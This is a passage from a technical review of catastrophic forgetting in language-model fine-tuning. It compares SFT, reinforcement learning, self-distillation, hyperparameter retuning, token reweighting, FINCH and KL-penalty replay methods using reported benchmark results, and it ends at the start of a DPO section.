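Forward KL averages over the target's responses, so it heavily penalises the concentrated model for nearly ruling out B, which the target gives about half the time. Reverse KL averages over the model's own responses, so it penalises the even model for giving C a third of the probability, and penalises the concentrated model less for missing B. Researchers therefore call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the distribution.

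### Why the simple intuition fails

If old abilities are one peak and the new task is another, a mode-covering method ought to keep both, while a mode-seeking one might abandon the old peak. SFT should then forget less than reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues found the opposite. They trained four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation that uses given numbers to reach a target. The SFT demonstrations were correct responses from Llama 3.3 70B. After each run, they measured the average accuracy lost on the other tasks, which also included mathematics and two safety tests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

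| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues explain the reversal with bell curves. Their target has an old peak at −3, with 75% of the probability, and a new peak at 3.5, with the other 25%. A model that is a single bell curve near the old peak can reach the new peak only by moving away from the old one or widening. By the time the model had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new peak, on a scale from 0 to 1, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, so the intuition holds for a model with one peak.

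It fails when the model starts with two peaks, one near the old position and a spare one at 0.5. Reverse KL moved the spare peak to the new position and left the old one almost unchanged. Forward KL, which used samples from the new peak only, also took probability from the old peak, whose overlap fell by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the two-peak case because it already has many kinds of behaviour. However, reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when they placed the new peak further from the spare one.

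Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, give exact formulas for a simpler version in which the two peaks do not overlap and already have the right shapes. Only the weight $w$ on the old peak can change. Forward KL on new data alone is $-\ln(1-w)$. Reverse KL to a target that keeps a weight $a$ on the old peak is

$$w\ln\frac{w}{a} + (1-w)\ln\frac{1-w}{1-a}$$

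With $a = 0.75$, the two losses pull in opposite directions:

| Weight on the old peak | Forward KL, new data only | Reverse KL, target keeps the old peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.39 |

The table varies both the target and the direction of the KL, and the target matters more here. Forward KL to the full target would also be lowest at a weight of 0.75. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if a fraction of the SFT data comes from the old peak, the best weight on that peak equals that fraction. SFT causes forgetting in this model because the data include no samples from the old peak, and changing the direction of the KL is only one way to prevent it.

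The example is also only a loose analogy for a language model. Its old and new behaviour share one fixed total of probability, whereas a language model's probabilities sum to one separately for each prompt. Making an answer to a chemistry question more probable therefore doesn't directly make an answer to a history question less probable. It can do so only by changing weights that both answers depend on, and the example has no shared weights.

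Chen and colleagues also tested which part of reinforcement learning protects old abilities. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare responses within a group, learned less than those trained with GRPO but usually forgot about as little. Chen and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from training on the model's current outputs. Fine-tuning on a single set of correct responses from the starting model still caused severe forgetting. Generating a new set at the start of each epoch mostly avoided it, and this takes much less computation than generating responses at every step.

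### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a single quantity that predicts forgetting under any training method. They propose the KL divergence from the starting model to the fine-tuned one, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

Here KL is computed relative to the starting model, not to a target as in the training objectives above. It would be a convenient warning sign of forgetting, since a developer could compute it during training without any data on old tasks.

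Most of the evidence comes from a small image classifier. Shenfeld and colleagues trained it to recognise clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different sets of answers could score perfectly. Across roughly 500 runs per method, a curve based on this KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. KL in the reverse direction explained 93%, total variation 80%, and the size of the weight changes between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure. In language models, this KL divergence explained 71%.

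They then separated on-policy data from another feature of reinforcement learning, which is that it also learns from wrong responses. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Correct responses only | Correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| From the current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| From outside | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples from the model and trains on the correct samples, so it amounts to SFT on constantly refreshed data. SimPO raises the probability of correct responses relative to incorrect ones. The two on-policy methods had similar results and caused little forgetting, while the two off-policy methods, also similar to each other, caused more. Negative examples therefore do not explain the advantage of reinforcement learning, at least for this model and task. The on-policy methods also reached the same accuracy with a smaller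 KL divergence from the starting model.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose the starting model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10 and gives wrong answers the other 0.40. Keeping only its correct samples produces a model that gives the two answers 0.83 and 0.17. The KL divergence from this new model to the starting one is $-\ln 0.60$, or 0.51, the lowest value possible for a model that is always right. If the demonstrations always use the rarer answer, SFT leads to a model with a divergence of $-\ln 0.10$, or 2.30. Both models are perfect on the task, but one has moved much further. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the nearest perfect model under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. (The proof concerns $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, the opposite direction from their predictor.)

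On this account, SFT should do equally well if its demonstrations are close to what the model would have written. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this in the image classifier, where SFT on the set of correct labels nearest to the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Which model wrote the demonstrations may matter in language models for the same reason. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model, though the two models also differed in ways other than family. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, using a very simple classifier, that entirely correct demonstrations can cause forgetting because training also fits their style.

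Later results weaken the claim that distance determines forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between distance and forgetting. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU, training on responses from the starting model moved it less than training on responses from a larger model (a KL of 39 against 48) but caused a bigger loss on other tasks (34.6 points against 28.9). In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two fine-tuned models had drifted equally far by another measure of distance, yet one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. Retention tests are therefore still necessary when the KL on the new task is small, though a large KL is a reason to run them sooner.

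### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a program or person to score each response, and many developers have only demonstrations. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses demonstrations for on-policy training. It relies on the fact that a model often performs better with an example in its prompt. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the demonstration, and another copy, the student, learns to respond as the teacher does without seeing it. Each training step works as follows:

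1. The student receives a question $x$ and writes a response $\hat{y}$.
2. The teacher receives the same question, the demonstration $c$, and an instruction to answer in its own way.
3. At every position in the student's response, both copies compute probabilities for the next token.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights move a small step, usually 1% to 5% of the way, towards the student's.

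The loss is

$$L_{\text{SDFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, c, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The paper presents the method with reverse KL, but its experiments used the forward KL shown here because it worked better. On-policy training therefore does not require reverse KL. The student's responses determine where the two copies are compared, and the direction determines how.

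The last step updates the teacher slowly because a fixed teacher gave stable but weaker results, and a teacher identical to the student made training unstable.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of tool-use questions without a demonstration and 100% with one. With the demonstration in its prompt, its KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT. The prompted model, which served as the teacher, was thus accurate and fairly close to the starting model. The next table shows accuracy after training on each task, with the average over six general tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, in brackets.

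| | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.1 (65.5) | 42.9 (65.5) | 30.1 (65.5) |
| SFT | 66.2 (53.4) | 63.2 (56.0) | 35.5 (60.2) |
| SDFT | 70.2 (64.5) | 70.6 (65.4) | 40.2 (65.4) |

SDFT learned more and forgot much less on all three tasks. However, Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the new task alone, which mattered a great deal for SFT.

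SDFT also took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. On chemistry it beat SFT by four points at 7 billion weights and seven at 14 billion, but it did worse than SFT at 3 billion, where the model made poor use of the demonstrations. It also worked poorly for teaching a model to write out its reasoning if the model did not already do so. Students sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text..." from a teacher that had been given a text, even though the students had not. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly stopped this.

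It is less clear how well SDFT teaches new facts. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on natural disasters from 2025, and it answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. Zhu and colleagues trained three models on recent news, and they scored at most 11% with SDFT and 35% to 49% with SFT. One possible reason for the difference is that the teacher in the disaster experiment was given the source article as well as the answer. On tool use, SDFT lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 52.6% to 35.1%, although its average on general tests did not change. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a student's early responses on unfamiliar material are often wrong, so the teacher can give little useful feedback on them. Their alternative, gold-conditioned distillation, compares the student and teacher on the demonstration instead of the student's response. Models trained this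 way learned the news about as well as with SFT and usually retained slightly more.

### Learning rate and batch size

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran four experiments from *Retaining by Doing* with its released data. They changed only the SFT learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and the batch size, which is the number of examples used to compute each update. Each result uses three random seeds. The last column shows the average change on the five tasks that the model was not being trained on.

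| Model and new task | Method | Learning rate | Batch size | New task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | SFT, original settings | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 128 | +9.34 | −33.00 |
| | SFT, retuned | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 16 | +12.13 | +0.55 |
| | GRPO | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 32 | +11.95 | −1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | SFT, original settings | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 128 | +22.56 | −25.92 |
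| | SFT, retuned | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 32 | +18.16 | −1.60 |
| | GRPO | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 32 | +21.39 | −1.97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | SFT, original settings | $1\times10^{-4}$ | 128 | +4.32 | −24.00 |
| | SFT, retuned | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 16 | +6.23 | −2.72 |
| | GRPO | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 32 | +8.65 | −0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | SFT, original settings | $1\times10^{-4}$ | 128 | +26.25 | −20.77 |
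| | SFT, retuned | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 16 | +24.61 | −3.88 |
| | GRPO | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 32 | +21.60 | −0.26 |

In the first experiment, the new settings turned a 33-point loss into a gain of about half a point, and the model also learned more. It gained 12.13 points on MMLU against GRPO's 11.95, but this difference is too small to be meaningful because GRPO's gain varied by about 4 points between seeds. Still, the result clearly shows that the off-policy method does not have to cause forgetting. GRPO kept some advantage in the other three experiments. With the 8-billion-weight model trained on IFEval, it learned more than SFT and forgot about as much. With the smaller model, GRPO learned more and forgot less when trained on MMLU. When trained on IFEval, it forgot less, but SFT learned 3 points more.

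The learning rate used in *Retaining by Doing* is uncertain. Its appendix gives $5\times10^{-6}$ for the larger models, but its released training script has $5\times10^{-5}$, the rate Joshi and colleagues used. The script is probably right, since the higher rate reproduced the severe forgetting, while the lower rate reduced the IFEval score by only 1.60 points.

Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate when training on the starting model's own responses. It reduced forgetting, but even after ten epochs the model didn't perform as well as it had at the higher rate. They concluded that SFT has to trade performance against forgetting. Joshi and colleagues lowered the batch size as well as the learning rate. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 gives eight times as many updates per epoch. Below the learning rate at which severe forgetting began, models trained with small batches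 generally learned as much as those trained with large ones, or more, without forgetting more.

The SDFT comparison changed in a similar way. On tool use, SFT with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and batches of 64 scored 67.4%, and its average on the six general tests fell to 54.3%. With $1\times10^{-5}$ and batches of 16, it scored 66.3% and kept an average of 63.5%, close to SDFT's 64.4%. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so the retuned model answered about one fewer correctly, while its general average was nine points higher. Choosing settings by the tool-use score alone would have selected the run with the lower general average. With a retuned second stage, the model trained with SFT also learned chemistry and then tool use without losing the chemistry.

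These results conflict with one part of *RL's Razor*, which found that Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters could reach high accuracy on chemistry through SFT only with substantial forgetting. Joshi and colleagues used the same chemistry data and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33.9% to 68.6%, with an average loss of 1.4 points across nine general abilities. That average includes a 9-point loss in instruction following, partly offset by a 6-point gain in programming, so someone whose product depends on exact formatting might still reject the model.

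Joshi and colleagues do not explain why the learning rate matters so much. Slower runs learning less can't be the whole explanation, because *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained tiny models on English and then on Spanish until each reached the same Spanish loss, and lower learning rates still caused less forgetting. Runs with lower rates also took more steps, and each further reduction in the rate helped less. Stopping early and training fewer weights don't change the size of the steps, so these results are compatible with Kalajdzievski's conclusion that neither method can avoid forgetting.

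Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separate the causes of forgetting most cleanly. They trained small models to imitate larger ones on medicine, science and Countdown, and independently varied who wrote the responses (student or teacher), the direction of the KL divergence, and the learning rate. With Llama models and a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$, the average over seven general tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At $5\times10^{-5}$ it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Who wrote the responses made much less difference, and in a closer comparison on Countdown the teacher's responses caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every case. The KL direction mainly affected how well the students learned the new tasks. Accuracy was 71% to 73% in every combination with forward KL, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. The experiments didn't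 include reinforcement learning, so they don't rule out a separate benefit from learning by reward.

### The remaining case for on-policy training

The strongest argument for on-policy training is now that poorly chosen settings do less damage. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and SDFT, using seven learning rates and three batch sizes for each. SDFT tolerated a wider range of learning rates before mild forgetting turned severe, and when it did forget severely, it usually lost less than SFT. This helps anyone who can do only one or two training runs, or who must keep abilities that no test covers. SDFT still needed tuning, because some of its settings also lost several points of general ability for almost no extra learning.

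After careful tuning of both methods, SDFT was still better than SFT on one task, the multiple-choice part of the American bar examination, where the model could learn more only by forgetting more. With the settings that gave the best sum of gain and retention, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while SDFT gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. When the average loss was limited to 3 points, SFT could gain only 7.3 points and SDFT 18.5. The difference in forgetting was largest in competition mathematics, which fell by about 19 points after SFT and 2 after SDFT. The two methods performed about equally on the chemistry and tool-use tasks.

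Joshi and colleagues did not test how sensitive GRPO is to its settings, so the evidence of greater robustness comes from SDFT. *RL's Razor* had compared many settings for both reinforcement learning and SFT and still found an advantage for reinforcement learning. Its SFT runs used learning rates of $1\times10^{-5}$ and above. No one has yet repeated its full comparison with a search for the SFT runs that forget least.

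On-policy data may also help a model learn the new task better. Piskorz and colleagues found that it improved performance on versions of Countdown harder than those the model had trained on, whether training used forward or reverse KL. The advantage did not reliably last through a later round of reinforcement learning.

### What accuracy leaves unknown

*RL's Razor*, *Retaining by Doing*, the SDFT paper, *Tune for Retention* and the study by Piskorz and colleagues all measure retention in language models only by benchmark scores, and none reports the NLL of the correct answers on the general tests. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* also report KL divergence, but only on the new task.

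This leaves the evidence for retuned SFT incomplete. In the experiment where Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.55 points, the other tasks all required written responses, so there are no probabilities of listed options to examine. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5% on MMLU after the retuned chemistry run, compared with 71.8% before, but its correct answers could still have become much less likely. The same doubt applies to on-policy methods. Reinforcement learning could also raise the NLL through overconfidence, because rewarding correct answers does nothing to keep a model's confidence in line with its accuracy.

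The closest measurements come from the training data. Zhu and colleagues looked at points in tool-use demonstrations where more than one next token was plausible. At these points, the starting model's five most probable tokens had 88% of the probability. Those same tokens had 5% after SFT and 10% after gold-conditioned distillation, while the demonstration's token had 94% after SFT and 86% after distillation. SFT thus removes most of the probability from alternatives on the data it trains on, but it is unknown whether correct answers to unrelated questions lose probability in a similar way.

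Multiple-choice accuracy was a poor warning sign of forgetting in these experiments. At the highest learning rate Joshi and colleagues tried, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests with written responses, but by 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. Neither the training loss nor the size of the weight changes separated the harmful runs from the harmless ones. If the NLL on multiple-choice questions rose sharply in the harmful runs, it could provide an early warning that takes little compute. Anyone with the saved checkpoints could check whether it did without further training.

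### How to choose and tune

With good demonstrations, ordinary SFT is a sensible first attempt because it takes the least compute and may be enough. Joshi and colleagues suggest a search that starts with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate in the middle of the range, which was $5\times10^{-6}$ to $1\times10^{-4}$ in their case. If general ability falls by more than 2 points, the next run uses a lower rate; otherwise it uses a higher one. Each run halves the remaining range. The developer then tries the next larger batch size at the best rate and keeps it only if the result improves. This search took four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for chemistry and tool use, but its settings for the bar examination were 2.7 points worse than the best.

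Those learning rates come from experiments that updated all the weights. LoRA training often uses higher rates (Zhu and colleagues used $1\times10^{-4}$ and $4\times10^{-4}$), so a developer who uses LoRA needs to find a new suitable range.

Each run needs a retention check, but the check can be fairly small. For Qwen2.5-7B, testing only MMLU, competition mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine abilities. These three tests cover both multiple-choice and written answers, and it makes sense to add tests for anything else the product depends on.

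Joshi and colleagues mainly choose the run with the highest sum of new-task gain and average retention. Under this rule, a 10-point gain on the new task offsets a 10-point average loss elsewhere, which few developers would accept if the loss were in refusals or medical knowledge. A safer rule is to choose the run with the best new-task score among those that stay within the limits set before training.

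If no SFT run meets the limits, SDFT is a reasonable next step when the model can use demonstrations well. A developer can test this before training by adding a demonstration to the prompt and measuring how much the answers improve. If they barely improve, SDFT will teach the model little. When a program can check the answers and the model already gets some of them right, the developer can use reinforcement learning or fine-tune each epoch on newly generated correct responses, which takes less compute. If the model almost never answers correctly, both methods will have too few correct answers to train on, and SFT with a low learning rate, perhaps with token reweighting or a KL penalty, is the more practical choice.

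## Loss functions and penalties that limit forgetting

A developer who must train on fixed demonstrations can still change the loss. Token weighting reduces the influence of tokens to which the model assigns low probability. A KL penalty penalizes divergence from the starting model, and its effect depends heavily on which text it covers. If the developer has both good and rejected responses, they can also use a preference loss such as DPO.

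### Why SFT pushes hardest on unlikely tokens

The SFT loss for a demonstration token with probability $p$ is $-\ln p$, and its derivative with respect to the token's logit is $p-1$. A training step therefore raises the logit in proportion to $1-p$, which is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01 and 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99.

Suppose a response has 95 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and 5 with a probability of 0.01. Under cross-entropy loss, the 5 unlikely tokens supply 84% of the total gradient on the correct tokens' logits. Some of them may carry the new fact the developer wants to teach. Others may be an unfamiliar wording of something the model already knows, and learning that wording changes the weights for little benefit.

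Token weighting multiplies each token's loss by a weight $w_t$:

$$L = -\sum_t w_t \ln p_t$$

The software treats $w_t$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the push becomes $w_t(1-p_t)$. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) puts several methods in this form. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) sets $w_t = p_t$, which makes the push largest at a probability of 0.5. The 5 unlikely tokens in the example above would then supply only 5% of the push. Focal loss instead uses a weight of $(1-p_t)^\gamma$, which favours unlikely tokens even more than SFT does.

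A weight based only on $p_t$ can't distinguish a token that contradicts a confident prediction from one where the model is uncertain. If the demonstration's token has a probability of 0.05, another token might have the remaining 0.95, or 19 others might have 0.05 each. DFT gives a weight of 0.05 in both cases. Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, which *PriFT* (2026) includes among its baselines, instead uses the entropy of the model's 20 most probable tokens, divided by the maximum possible entropy. The weight is about 0.07 in the first case and 1 in the second.

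### When favouring the model's own predictions helps

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied a family of losses that includes SFT:

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes $-\ln p$. At $\alpha = 1$ it is $1-p$, which has the same gradient as DFT. The push on the token's logit is $p^\alpha(1-p)$:

| Probability of the token | SFT | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 10$ |
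|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | almost 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.035 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.009 |

They trained base models on mathematics, medical questions and puzzles that ask for a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. The table shows one model for each domain, with accuracy in per cent. The second column is the average probability that the model assigned to the training tokens before fine-tuning.

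| Domain and model | Average probability before | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy with $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Word puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

In mathematics, the models already predicted most of the training text well, and training on the unlikely tokens did more harm than good. Ordinary SFT loss scored 32.0% when it skipped every token with a probability below 0.2, nearly as high as the $1-p$ loss. In the puzzles, the models gave the right answers very low probability, so the $1-p$ loss did little to raise it.

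Li and colleagues also report that the $1-p$ loss became more useful as models grew. On general instructions, a judge preferred responses from models trained with this loss to those from SFT models 42% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 57% at 14 billion. However, they used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ for the smaller model and $10^{-6}$ for the larger one, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

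The average probability of the training tokens is a sensible check before using such a loss, and computing it takes one pass through the data. It can mislead when the dataset teaches facts in ordinary prose, because most tokens will be easy to predict but the few that matter will not. These experiments also measured only the trained task, so they show how token weighting affects performance on that task but not whether it reduces forgetting.

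### TALR

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, did measure both. Their method, token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), chooses weights that minimise

$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \tau \sum_i w_i \ln w_i$$

where $\ell_i = -\ln p_i$ and the weights sum to one. The first term favours easy tokens, and the second keeps the weight from concentrating on a few of them. The solution is proportional to

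$$w_i = e^{-\ell_i/\tau} = p_i^{1/\tau}$$

TALR uses this expression directly, with a lower limit that keeps the weights of hard tokens from reaching zero. A token whose loss equals $\tau$ gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times that loss gets 0.05. $\tau$ follows the median loss in each batch, so it falls as the model learns.

Lin and colleagues trained three models, with 3 to 4 billion weights each, to calculate medical scores from patient notes. The general score is the average result on tests of instruction following, school mathematics and programming. The table gives percentages averaged over the three models. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the starting model.

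| Method | Learning rate | Medical score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 53.4 | 69.2 |
| TALR | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 50.1 | 71.7 |
| SFT | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| TALR | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| WiSE-FT | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 40.1 | 64.4 |

At the higher learning rate, TALR scored 1.7 points lower than SFT on the medical task but 12 points higher on general ability. Lowering the learning rate had a much larger effect, raising SFT's general score by 31 points while reducing its medical score by 2.4. Lin and colleagues therefore advise developers to lower the learning rate first and add TALR only if they need a better balance. This advice fits the later experiments with retuned SFT.

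TALR takes almost no extra computation, but its main drawback is that the model learns less when the unlikely tokens contain what it needs to learn. In the medical data, the few unlikely tokens often carried specialist knowledge, such as the factor for converting one drug dose to another. Prashant and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors and tested it with multiple-choice questions. Its score rose from 53.5% before training to 83.5% with SFT, 62.5% with TALR and only 55.8% with DFT. DFT did even worse in *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026), which taught three models facts from technical documents and recent biomedical articles. It improved recall of the new facts by 2.9 points, compared with 15.2 for SFT, and still lost slightly more general ability than SFT did.

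### FINCH

Prashant and colleagues propose FINCH, which adjusts the learning rate for each batch instead of changing the loss. It takes smaller steps when a batch is hard overall, but hard tokens keep their full weight relative to the other tokens in the same batch.

The rule comes from an upper bound on the rise in the NLL of old tasks. For one step with learning rate $\eta_i$ and batch loss $L_i$,

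$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta_i\sqrt{L_i} + C_2\,\eta_i^2 L_i$$

The square root appears because the length of the gradient is at most a constant times $\sqrt{L_i}$. Setting the learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{L_i}$ keeps the bound the same at every step. In practice, FINCH uses a running average of the loss, $\bar{L}_i$, and a maximum rate:

$$\eta_i = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{L}_i + \varepsilon}},\ \eta_{\max}\right)$$

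FINCH raises the learning rate as the loss falls, whereas most schedules lower it towards the end of training. With $\eta_{\text{base}} = 10^{-5}$, the rate is $5\times10^{-6}$ at a loss of 4 and $2\times10^{-5}$ at a loss of 0.25.

The next table shows the results for the invented authors. The last three columns are changes in percentage points from the starting model. The general average covers HellaSwag, MMLU, IFEval and WinoGrande (a test of common sense). In HaluEval, the model must pick the invented answer from a pair.

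| Method | New facts | General average | TruthfulQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 | −13.9 | −9.8 |
| TALR | 62.5% | −2.5 | −5.4 | +5.1 |
| DFT | 55.8% | −1.1 | −4.9 | +2.7 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | −2.6 | +3.3 |

FINCH learned the new facts about as well as SFT and lost almost no general performance on average. SFT with a lower learning rate and an ordinary schedule lost 1.5 points on average but reached only 65.8% on the new facts, so lowering the rate may work less well for facts than for skills. Summed across two models and three tasks, the average general losses were 61.9 points for SFT and 3.9 for FINCH.

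FINCH uses no extra memory and adds one setting to tune. The model's stated confidence still became less accurate, with its Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and correctness) rising by 9.1 points, compared with 14.7 after SFT. Llama 3 8B also lost 4.2 points on HellaSwag. The theoretical bound assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam, and Su and Zhang found that first-order predictions of forgetting fail quickly with Adam. The support for FINCH therefore comes from its benchmark scores, on models of up to 8 billion weights.

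### What the strength of a KL penalty trades away

A KL penalty compares the model with a frozen copy of the starting model during training. The penalised loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_h\big[\text{KL}(p_0(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid h))\big]$$

Here $h$ is a prompt with the response so far, $p_0$ is the starting model and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the logits is $\lambda(p_\theta - p_0)$, which is zero at the start of fine-tuning and grows as the model moves away from $p_0$.

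If the penalty applies to the demonstrations themselves, it competes directly with the new data. At a position where the demonstration's token is $y$, the combined loss is lowest when

$$p_\theta(y) = \frac{1 + \lambda\,p_0(y)}{1+\lambda}$$

Suppose the starting model gives the right token a probability of 0.10. SFT alone would push that probability towards 1. A penalty would stop it at 0.82 with $\lambda = 0.25$, at 0.55 with $\lambda = 1$ and at 0.28 with $\lambda = 4$. A strong penalty on positions like this prevents the model from learning the answer.

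The developer can avoid this conflict by applying the penalty to other text, such as answers to general questions. The two terms then compete only through the weights they share. This takes more computation, because each update must run the extra text through the model in training, and also through the frozen copy unless the developer has saved the copy's probabilities in advance.

### InstructReplay

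The choice of text made a large difference in Shi and colleagues' experiments. They fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini on 9,600 questions with short answers from each of two fields. Before training, each model answered 9,600 general instructions covering instruction following, academic subjects, mathematics, code and translation, and these answers were saved. Each update used 32 new examples and 32 saved answers, with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda = 0.25$ on the saved answers.

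They compared this method, InstructReplay, with versions that changed what the model had to stay close to. The table gives averages in percentage points over the three models and two fields. The last column counts only declines on IFEval, MMLU, mathematics, reasoning and programming.

| Text that restrains the model | New facts learned | IFEval | MMLU | Average loss on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
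| None (SFT) | 15.2 | −44.9 | −0.4 | 28.1 |
| The new answers, with a KL penalty | 14.0 | −43.3 | +0.1 | 20.6 |
| Text the model wrote without a prompt, with a KL penalty | 15.6 | −14.2 | −0.8 | 9.2 |
| A dataset's answers to general instructions, with SFT | 15.7 | −7.4 | −5.3 | 7.5 |
| The model's own answers to them, with SFT | 15.0 | −4.0 | −0.9 | 3.1 |
| The model's own answers to them, with a KL penalty (InstructReplay) | 15.5 | −2.6 | −1.3 | 2.4 |

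The source of the replayed text mattered more than the form of the loss. Ordinary SFT on the model's own saved answers did almost as well as the KL penalty, and it needs no frozen copy of the model during training. Applying the penalty to the new answers did little to preserve instruction following. However, it covered only about a tenth as many tokens, so that comparison is less even than the others.

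Most of the damage from SFT came with shorter replies. The new training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and after training on them, the models' typical response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. When a prompt asked for a letter, SmolLM3 wrote 155 words before SFT and a single sentence afterward. InstructReplay kept typical lengths within 15% of the original.

Shi and colleagues tried four penalty strengths on two of the models. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.25 cut the average loss from 20.3 to 1.4 points in Qwen3 and from 25.1 to 4.7 in SmolLM3. At $\lambda = 4$, Qwen3 forgot slightly less but learned a quarter fewer new facts.

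The method doubles the number of examples per update, and the replayed text contained about ten times as many tokens as the new data. Training small models this way still takes little compute, at most 2.2 GPU-hours per model on the biomedical articles. Later fine-tuning runs from the same starting model can also reuse the saved answers.

The replayed instructions resemble the general tests, so the results may not extend to abilities those instructions don't cover, such as refusing harmful requests or reading long documents. Every method that updated all the weights used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, so the 28-point loss may not be typical of well-tuned SFT. Even so, replay is the most convincing of these methods for teaching new facts, because it protected long written answers without slowing learning.

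### How DPO can make a preferred response less likely

For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ to the same prompt, the DPO loss is

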